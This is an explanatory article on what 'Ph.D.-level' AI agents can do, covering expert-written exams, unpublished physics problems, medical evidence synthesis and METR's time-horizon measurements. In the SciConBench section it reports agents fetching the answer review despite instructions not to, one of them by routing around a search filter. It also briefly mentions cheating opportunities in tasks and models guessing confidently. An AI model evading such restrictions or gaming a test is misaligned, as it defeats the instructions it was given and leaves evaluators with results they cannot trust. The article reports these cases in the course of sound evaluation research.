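# Ph.D.-level AI agents: what they can do and what the evidence supports

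## What "Ph.D.-level agent" means and where the phrase came from

A "Ph.D.-level agent" is an AI system that supposedly can do the work of a person with a doctorate. Unlike a chatbot, which replies to a message, an agent pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. The phrase reached a wide public through *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon*, a column that the American news site Axios published on 19 January 2025.

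Axios predicted that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would announce a breakthrough in "Ph.D.-level super-agents" within weeks. These agents would work with the "precision, speed, and creativity you'd expect from a Ph.D.-level professional", and could turn generative AI into "a true replacement for human workers". Axios also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would brief US officials privately on 30 January.

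The column gave three examples. Asked for new payment software, the agent would design it, test it and deliver a working product. For an investment decision, it would go through thousands of sources and weigh the risks, faster and better than a team of people. It could also plan a staff retreat, including the schedule, travel, handouts and a private room for dinner. Employers do not ordinarily require a doctorate for these tasks, which are the work of engineers, financial analysts and office assistants. "Ph.D.-level" seems to have meant something like "very capable", and Axios offered no test for whether an agent had reached that level.

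Axios also called the AI world "full of hype", noted that investors gain when small advances look like big ones, and conceded that most people struggled to get human-quality work from the models then available. It warned that the models' tendency to make things up would matter more once they acted on their own, and that the vision would fail unless customers could trust agents with a task. It quoted Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, who had complained two days earlier of "vague AI hype on social media" and added that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain".

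Others were even more skeptical. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, called the column "rather breathless" and reported that Altman had just posted that "Twitter hype is out of control again". The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to unveil "Ph.D.-level super-agents"* noted that OpenAI itself had announced the closed-door briefing, which made it less secret than it sounded.

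Altman did meet members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *AI+* (2025), and OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, was to demonstrate unreleased technology off the record. Days later OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online*, a reprint from The New York Times, reports that Weil had shown the officials a dossier on Albert Einstein, prepared for an imaginary Senate hearing on Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. Weil said the tool needed five to 30 minutes for research that might take a person 30 minutes to 30 days. OpenAI admitted that it could confuse rumours with authoritative information and often failed to convey its own uncertainty. Deep Research comes fairly close to the investment example but is far from producing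 finished payment software. The retreat example matches a later product, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* advertised for booking offsites, among other things.

The comparison with a doctorate predates the column. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told an audience at Dartmouth College that computers might show "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" in the coming years (Golec, 2024, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*). She likened GPT-3, an earlier model, to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Asked for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*). A columnist in The Dartmouth (2024), the college's student newspaper, objected that the grand phrase apparently meant only a better score on a test of 448 multiple-choice questions.

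A month after Murati's talk, OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale of progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people across the board. PYMNTS, a business news site, relayed the details from Bloomberg. Level 2 systems, "Reasoners", solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. Level 3 systems, "Agents", can spend several days acting for a user. OpenAI's scale therefore put doctoral-level problem-solving and prolonged independent action at separate levels. The phrase "Ph.D.-level super-agents" combined the two and omitted Murati's qualifier "for specific tasks".

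### Models, agents and harnesses

An agent is built on a *model*, a learned function that takes in context (text, and often images or video) and returns an output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses (2026)* writes this as *y* = LM(*c*), where *c* is the context and *y* the output. A model takes no action by itself. It produces text, which may include a request to run a search or open a file.

An *agent* is a model combined with software that carries out such requests and feeds the results back to the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, executes an action, observes the result and repeats. In the investment example, the model might first request a company's annual report. The software fetches the report and adds it to the context, then the model processes it and requests a competitor's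 figures. The loop continues until the model produces a finished analysis or the software stops the run.

The software around the model is called the *harness*, or sometimes the scaffold. It determines what input the model receives, which tools it can use, where it keeps notes, how it recovers from a failure and when it has to stop. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used harnesses for programming.

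A test of an agent is therefore always a test of a model and a harness together. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a restrictive harness can limit a capable model's performance. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system anyway, because that is what people use. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after picking up a calculator. A claim such as "this model works at Ph.D. level" is incomplete unless it includes the tools, time and computing power the model had.

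### Benchmarks and human baselines

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) distinguish the phenomenon people want to measure, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key.

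*Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is how well a score supports a claim about the phenomenon being measured. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Similarly, a high score on a chemistry exam may not predict how well a model does a chemist's work. Of the 445 benchmarks the team reviewed, all from conferences up to 2024, fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Newer benchmarks for agents may well do better, but this has to be shown for each one.

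"Ph.D.-level" is a comparison with people, so it also needs a *human baseline*, the score or time that people achieve on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to be tested under the same conditions, including the instructions, answer format and tools. They propose sampling ordinary adults with at least a secondary education, which suits their purpose of measuring general intelligence. A doctoral claim instead needs a baseline from doctorate holders working in their own field, with enough time and some reason to try hard. Beating a biologist's score on questions about quantum mechanics, for example, would be little evidence of Ph.D.-level ability.

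Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and found a baseline in 49. Only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the human participants. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model outscored people who had enough time to do their best.

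Tasks also differ in how they can be marked. A *verifiable task* has a result that a program or an answer key can check, such as code that must pass certain tests. An *open-ended task* has no fixed measure of success, so experts have to judge the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that automatic checking is objective, repeatable and cheap, but limits a test to work whose success can be defined in advance. That excludes much of research, such as choosing which hypotheses deserve attention, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed and it is time to start over.

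One job can contain both kinds of work. A program can check whether payment software adds up a bill correctly, but experienced engineers have to judge whether the design is sensible and whether a bank should trust it, and they may disagree. Expert judgment is inconsistent in research too. Kirgis and colleagues note that when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

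### What a doctorate certifies

Universities define fairly exactly what "Ph.D.-level" means for a person. The British definition is in *The Frameworks for Higher Education Qualifications of UK Degree-Awarding Bodies* (2024), published by QAA, the country's quality agency for universities. A doctoral graduate has acquired a substantial body of knowledge at the forefront of a discipline and understands its research techniques in detail. The graduate can also design and carry out a project, and adjust it when unforeseen problems come up. Above all, the graduate has created new knowledge "of a quality to satisfy peer review", meaning that other specialists would accept it as sound and worth publishing. Graduates should be fit for jobs that demand "largely autonomous initiative in complex and unpredictable situations".

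Doctoral candidates write a thesis and defend it in person, usually before at least one examiner from their own university and one from outside, according to QAA's *Doctoral Degree Characteristics Statement* (2020). Their work is independent in the sense that they do the project themselves, though they have a supervisor throughout. The British framework expects a doctorate to take the equivalent of three full-time years. In the United States, doctorates awarded in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

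A doctoral candidate has to meet the standard in full, a rule people ignore when they loosely call AI "Ph.D.-level." Universities are not allowed to let brilliance in one respect make up for the absence of another, so a candidate who knows the whole literature but contributes nothing new to it can at best leave with a lower degree.

### Five claims in one phrase

Applied to an agent, the phrase can mean at least five things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

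| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent knows what a Ph.D. holder knows | Expert-written exam questions, with doctorate holders' scores for comparison |
| It completes well-specified expert tasks | Timed tasks with automatic scoring, alongside the times or scores of human experts |
| It does original research | Open-ended research projects that experts judge; published discoveries, with an account of what the people involved contributed |
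| It works reliably without supervision | Repeated trials of the same work; long tasks; records of how often a person had to step in |
| It can replace a professional | Comparisons with professionals' finished work on real assignments; records of agents in daily use |

Knowledge, execution, originality and independence are all part of the definition of a Ph.D. The claim that an agent can replace a worker came from Axios' phrase "true replacement for human workers", as no university certifies that its graduates can take over somebody's job.

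Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next. A well-specified task can be very hard and still leave out most of what makes research difficult, because somebody else has already chosen the question and decided what counts as success. A system can also produce original work without being reliable. Suppose it makes one original discovery in a thousand attempts. If a proof checker can easily reject the other 999, the system is a valuable research tool, but it is still too unreliable to manage a company's accounts unsupervised.

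Whether an agent can replace a professional depends on things a doctorate doesn't cover, such as what the agent costs, how well it works with colleagues and who is responsible for its mistakes. Many professionals also never do original research, so an agent could take over such a job with abilities far below doctoral level. The claim about replacement could therefore be true even if the claim about research is false.

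These distinctions seldom matter much with people. Someone who can answer advanced questions in a field has usually spent years working in it, and learned while doing so to run a project, notice mistakes and carry on after a setback. An employer can reasonably infer those skills from the degree. A machine learns to answer exam questions in a different way, so the same inference is not justified. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems lack some of the abilities behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking, and that people's intuitions about how a system's success on one task will carry over to another are therefore "dramatically off the mark".

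Researchers call such an uneven set of abilities "jagged". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adds that a strength can hide a weakness. For example, a system that cannot retain what it learns between sessions may seem to remember because it is good at looking things up.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same distinction in September 2025. Futurism quotes him dismissing competitors' talk of "PhD intelligences" as "nonsense", while granting that the systems "have some capabilities that are PhD level".

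## Exam questions written by experts

The first numerical measure of "Ph.D.-level" AI was an exam called GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Rein and colleagues released it in 2023, and it is the test that the columnist in The Dartmouth complained about. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four options, and tried to make the answers impossible to look up.

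*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the human scores. People who had a Ph.D. in the relevant field, or were working toward one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed. Skilled non-experts got 34%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, although they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. According to Abram (2026) in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, these non-experts had Ph.D.s in other subjects.

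Researchers mostly use a subset called GPQA Diamond. It contains 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced that its new model o1 was the first to beat people with Ph.D.s on Diamond. o1 scored 77%. The experts, whom OpenAI had recruited itself, scored just under 70%, according to press coverage reposted by the website Human Progress. o1 got 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry, so outside physics it did no better than the experts' overall average. OpenAI added that o1 was not "more capable than a PhD in all respects", and was only better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

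The "Ph.D. level" on this exam depends heavily on which doctorate holders take it. A question got into Diamond only if two experts had answered it correctly, so those experts have a perfect record on this subset. The people OpenAI recruited also had doctorates, but they missed nearly a third of the questions.

By 2026 none of this much affected the comparison between models and doctorate holders. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, lists that model at 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and five others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at 92.6% to 95.3%. The best and worst of the six differ by about seven questions. Models have outscored doctorate holders on GPQA for two years, and the test can no longer rank the leading models.

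### Harder questions and a disputed answer key

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI set out to write an exam that would last longer. They released *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) in January 2025, and Scale AI describes it as "the last academic exam of its kind for AI".

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe an exam with 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, 41% of them in mathematics. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes by submitting questions. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a particular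 bone in a hummingbird supports, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. The rules allowed contributors to submit questions about trivia and local customs as well as graduate-level problems.

Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the organisers rejected questions that the models could answer. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 produced questions that passed this check. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine these questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

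The best score on the full exam in early 2025 was 8%, by o1. The exam's makers point out that the score was low partly because they had removed questions that models of the time could answer. The score therefore doesn't measure how much of experts' knowledge o1 had. The published results include no score for human experts. GPT-5 later reached 25%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

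The screening also favoured questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can answer 800 of the other 950. The screening removes those 800 but almost none of the faulty 50, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to about 25% before any reviewer has looked at them. These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs in any exam built this way, and reviewers have to be very thorough to undo it.

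In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists checked model results on six benchmarks, including the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They determined whether each apparent failure was the fault of the model, the grader or the benchmark, then rescored the models after repairing or excluding the flawed material. They concluded that the evaluations were broken and that models had nearly saturated the leading physics benchmarks. Errors in an answer key usually make models look worse than they are. A model that answers every question correctly can't score 100% on a faulty key, so one that does has probably had access to the answers.

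The exam's makers invited corrections from the public after the release. Scale AI also reports an audit that removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, and replaced some of them. The two organisations have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, half of these test reasoning and half test knowledge. The firm tests models on them without tools. In October 2026, its *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. That score is not comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2%, because Fable 5.2 answered a different set of questions and used tools.

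### Unpublished problems

A model can do well on a published exam because the questions, or discussions of them, were in its training data. Researchers call this *contamination*. The obvious remedy is to use unpublished problems.

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. In its September table, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the current version of Tier 4, the hardest level, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. OpenAI describes the benchmark as saturated.

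Epoch AI has disclosed that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as the software company Vellum notes on its blog. This arrangement was the "math benchmarking scandal" in the title of Meyer's 2025 article. A developer with access to the problems could tune a model toward them even without training on the answers. Still, Anthropic's model came within ten points of Astra without such access, and agents have solved famous open problems, whose answers could not have leaked because nobody knew them.

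Physics has a more open test, *TheoPhysEval*, for which Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems because a solver uses known techniques to extend a known result. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer helped. A world expert could typically solve such a problem in about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer.

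One problem asks for the Page time of a certain black-hole-like system, which is roughly when information starts to escape from it. A solver has to find a paper that treats a similar system in five dimensions, rewrite its equations for four, and solve them numerically, taking care at the points where numerical methods can fail. One of that paper's authors took about a day.

The team gave each problem to five agents without hints. Every agent could write and run code, but could search the web on only one of the two tracks.

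| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

GLM did worse with the web mainly because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems. Astra's 49 solutions cost $116 in total, under $3 per problem. Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. The team at first thought Astra had got several more wrong, but when they checked with the contributors, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected versions every time.

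With 50 problems and one run per agent, the uncertainty is fairly large. A score of 49 out of 50 has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 89% to almost 100%. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leaks. No group of physicists took the test, and the comparison with experts rests on estimates of how long they would need. These limitations don't come close to explaining a near-perfect score on problems this difficult. The team thinks some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations.

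The results also show that GPQA scores now do little to distinguish models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is less than a point behind Astra on GPQA Diamond but solved 15 fewer of these problems. On the Page time problem, both Gemini and GLM found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

### Drawing conclusions from imperfect studies

Each of the physics problems has one right answer, but medical experts often have to decide what imperfect and conflicting studies show together. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with SciConBench, a benchmark of about 9,200 questions from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. A *systematic review* gathers the relevant studies on a question, judges their quality and states what they jointly support. Doctors and health authorities rely on Cochrane's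 reviews.

The agent receives the question that a review set out to answer, searches for evidence online and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. In the "clean-room" setting, the harness hides the review itself, pages that mention Cochrane and search results newer than the review. Without these filters, agents tend to look up the finished review, sometimes even when told not to. One model used a review's catalogue number from memory to fetch the text through a database that the filter had missed.

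For scoring, a model breaks the agent's conclusion and Cochrane's into single facts. *Precision* is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. *Recall* is the share of the facts in Cochrane's conclusion that the agent's conclusion covers. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

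Suppose an agent states ten facts, and the Cochrane review supports six, contradicts one and does not cover the other three. Precision is the share supported (0.6) times the share not contradicted (0.9), or 0.54. If the agent includes four of the review's eight facts, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.52.

No agent did that well in the clean room. The main comparison used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. The best agent in it, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 in the clean room and 0.508 when it could find the review. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room. Depending on the agent, 45% to 84% of the conclusions in the main comparison contradicted the review at least once. The team read 20 of the agents' logs and found failures in combining the evidence in 18, such as treating very uncertain evidence as firm or inventing an effect size. Only six had failures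 in finding or selecting sources.

The low scores exaggerate the gap between agents and human experts, though it is hard to say by how much. A true statement lowers an agent's precision if it isn't in the review. There is also no independent human baseline. Cochrane's own conclusions score 0.95, but that mostly confirms that the scoring works. A second team of doctors writing from scratch might score well below that, since two doctors who checked the same facts for precision agreed on only 69% of them. Any expert would still count an invented effect size as an error, and a doctor could act on it.

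### Guessing

Most exams score a wrong answer the same as a blank. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that the main score on Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. The exam's makers also asked models how confident they were, and found that they were often very confident in wrong answers.

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, measures guessing directly. Models answer 3,000 questions without tools, and the test scores their accuracy and "hallucination rate" separately. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

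Suppose a model gets 2,000 of the 3,000 questions right, answers 590 wrongly and declines 410. Its hallucination rate is 59%, because it gave wrong answers to 590 of the 1,000 questions it didn't get right. Of the 2,590 answers it gave, 23% were wrong. A second model that gets 2,900 right, answers 59 wrongly and declines 41 has the same hallucination rate, although only 2% of its answers are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless, so the rate makes sense only alongside accuracy.

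Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. More accurate models do not necessarily hallucinate less. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test but did worse on hallucination than other leading models, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

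An agent with a search engine could look up many of these answers, so the rates probably overstate how often it would mislead a user in practice. But it first has to identify which questions need a search. A client expects a specialist to say when they don't know the answer, and if a model guesses on half of such questions, the client can't tell which answers to check.

### From exam scores to professional ability

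OpenAI has argued that these scores reveal a lot about an agent's ability to do an expert's job. When it presented GPT-5.2's results, it wrote that progress on tests like FrontierMath reflects general reasoning that carries over "directly into scientific workflows such as coding, data analysis, and experimental design". "Humanity's Last Exam" is more cautious, stating that a high score on its test would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

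Results on exam questions call for caution because the questions are short, include only the information needed to answer them, and have known answers. According to Abram, test designers face a dilemma because an agent may retrieve the solution to a solved problem, but nobody can be sure that its answer to an unsolved one is right.

TheoPhysEval avoids much of this dilemma because its contributors had solved the problems without publishing the solutions. Its problems are also much longer than ordinary exam questions. An agent has to find the relevant theory, adapt it, write code and check the output. Astra got 49 of these answers right, which is hard to explain by recall alone.

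Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems without the web, including some that depend on detailed formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This weakens the results less than it might seem to, because physicists also memorise formulas, and a doctorate partly certifies knowledge of the literature. Applying a remembered formula correctly to a new case takes expertise, unlike recalling the answer. Unpublished problems make it possible to distinguish the two, as long as the answers are also new.

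Exam questions written by experts are still open to the objection that somebody else chose the problem. Chandra and colleagues use this to explain why agents have not yet led a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite calculating so well. Physicists first have to construct a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it, and turn that question into something they can calculate. An agent given a TheoPhysEval problem starts after those steps are done. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting, and in the team's experience current agents are poor at this. Agents also seem to lack physicists' shared sense of which problems matter. When asked for new problems, they dwell on details that a person might find dull. The team stresses that these are impressions from their own work and conversations, which they could not quantify, and that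 other researchers may have had different experiences.

Supervisors often set problems like these for graduate students who are just starting research, to teach them the literature and the techniques. Until recently, some of the 50 could have served as a beginner's first project and led to an original result. Chandra and colleagues now advise against assigning such problems unless everyone understands that the work is for practice.

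## Timed tasks with automatic scoring

Physicists wrote TheoPhysEval's problems and could estimate how long an expert would need for each one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

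METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, explains that agents had more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than carrying out any single step. They could not reliably do even a remote assistant's computer work. METR chose to measure task length because agents didn't seem to lack knowledge.

The resulting graph plots horizons against the models' release dates and became one of the most widely shared charts in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often post it to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

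### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, uses tasks from two existing collections, HCAST (mostly software problems) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research), and adds 66 new short tasks. Each task is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check.

A task also has to be one coherent piece of work, according to METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

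METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

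METR selects these people for professional experience and does not require a doctorate, so a horizon compares an agent with a capable contractor, not directly with a Ph.D. holder.

The agent then attempts each task several times. METR currently uses six separate runs, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for the original study. Before the main test, METR chooses a harness using a small practice set and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

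Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. METR knows *t* for each task and whether each run succeeded, and finds the *h* and *b* that best fit those results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. With a larger *b*, *p* drops more steeply as tasks get longer.

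For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, an eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so *p* is 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter, and *p* is about 77%. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which is ln(4)/0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in practice, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Someone who needs this agent to succeed four times out of five therefore has to limit it to tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

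The 80% horizon isn't really a second measurement, though. One of the paper's main authors explains in a METR note on the method's limitations that the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. If an agent improves only at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. Measuring a 99% horizon requires a much larger and cleaner set of tasks.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between those tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so for many tasks, running the agent again would not help.

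METR estimates its uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws random samples from its tasks and runs, refits the curve to each sample, and measures how much the horizon changes. Repeating the whole analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits. The resulting intervals are wide because a horizon can depend on a handful of long tasks.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of a little under an hour, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This steady growth attracted attention, rather than the horizons themselves, which were modest.

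METR revised the test in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR dropped or repaired tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for cheating. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which made only a small difference. The table shows horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals, for five models that METR measured on both suites.

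| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same. Every new estimate in the table lies inside the old interval, which is consistent with the uncertainty METR reported. A difference of 10% or 20% between two models' horizons is too small to distinguish from noise.

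The estimated trend also became steeper, because older models' horizons went down and newer models' went up. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The choice of tasks can therefore change the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, even when the same organisation chooses them on similar principles.

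The new suite was soon nearly saturated too, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To locate a 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, so the estimate from the fitted curve is a guess.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes this happening to Claude Opus 4.6. The model had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but saw those counts as good evidence of a large improvement.

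In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR still judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research and development projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment on the trend and other evidence because the task results could no longer settle the question.

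METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones. It also has more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment, where the models fell short of people.

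*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Both press accounts also say that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is roughly the figure Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023.

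The new numbers fit the old ones quite well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about one hour in early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's, about a year and a half later, was about a working week, or 40 hours. That is a little over five doublings, or one about every three and a half months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original pace.

"About a working week" is still a rough figure. METR's intervals have typically extended by a factor of two in each direction, and by more near the upper limit of what a suite can measure. If the new suite is no more precise, the true horizon could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours.

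Progress this fast has been hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered that much too cautious and guessed over 100 hours, if it could still be measured. The reported figure of a working week falls between the two forecasts, although the tasks have changed since the forecasts were made.

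### What a working week means here

A horizon of 40 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 40 hours, though people often take it to mean that an agent can run by itself for that long. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they write code in one go and need to look up less, so an agent might finish a 40-hour task in a day or less. An agent that runs for a week may also be making little progress.

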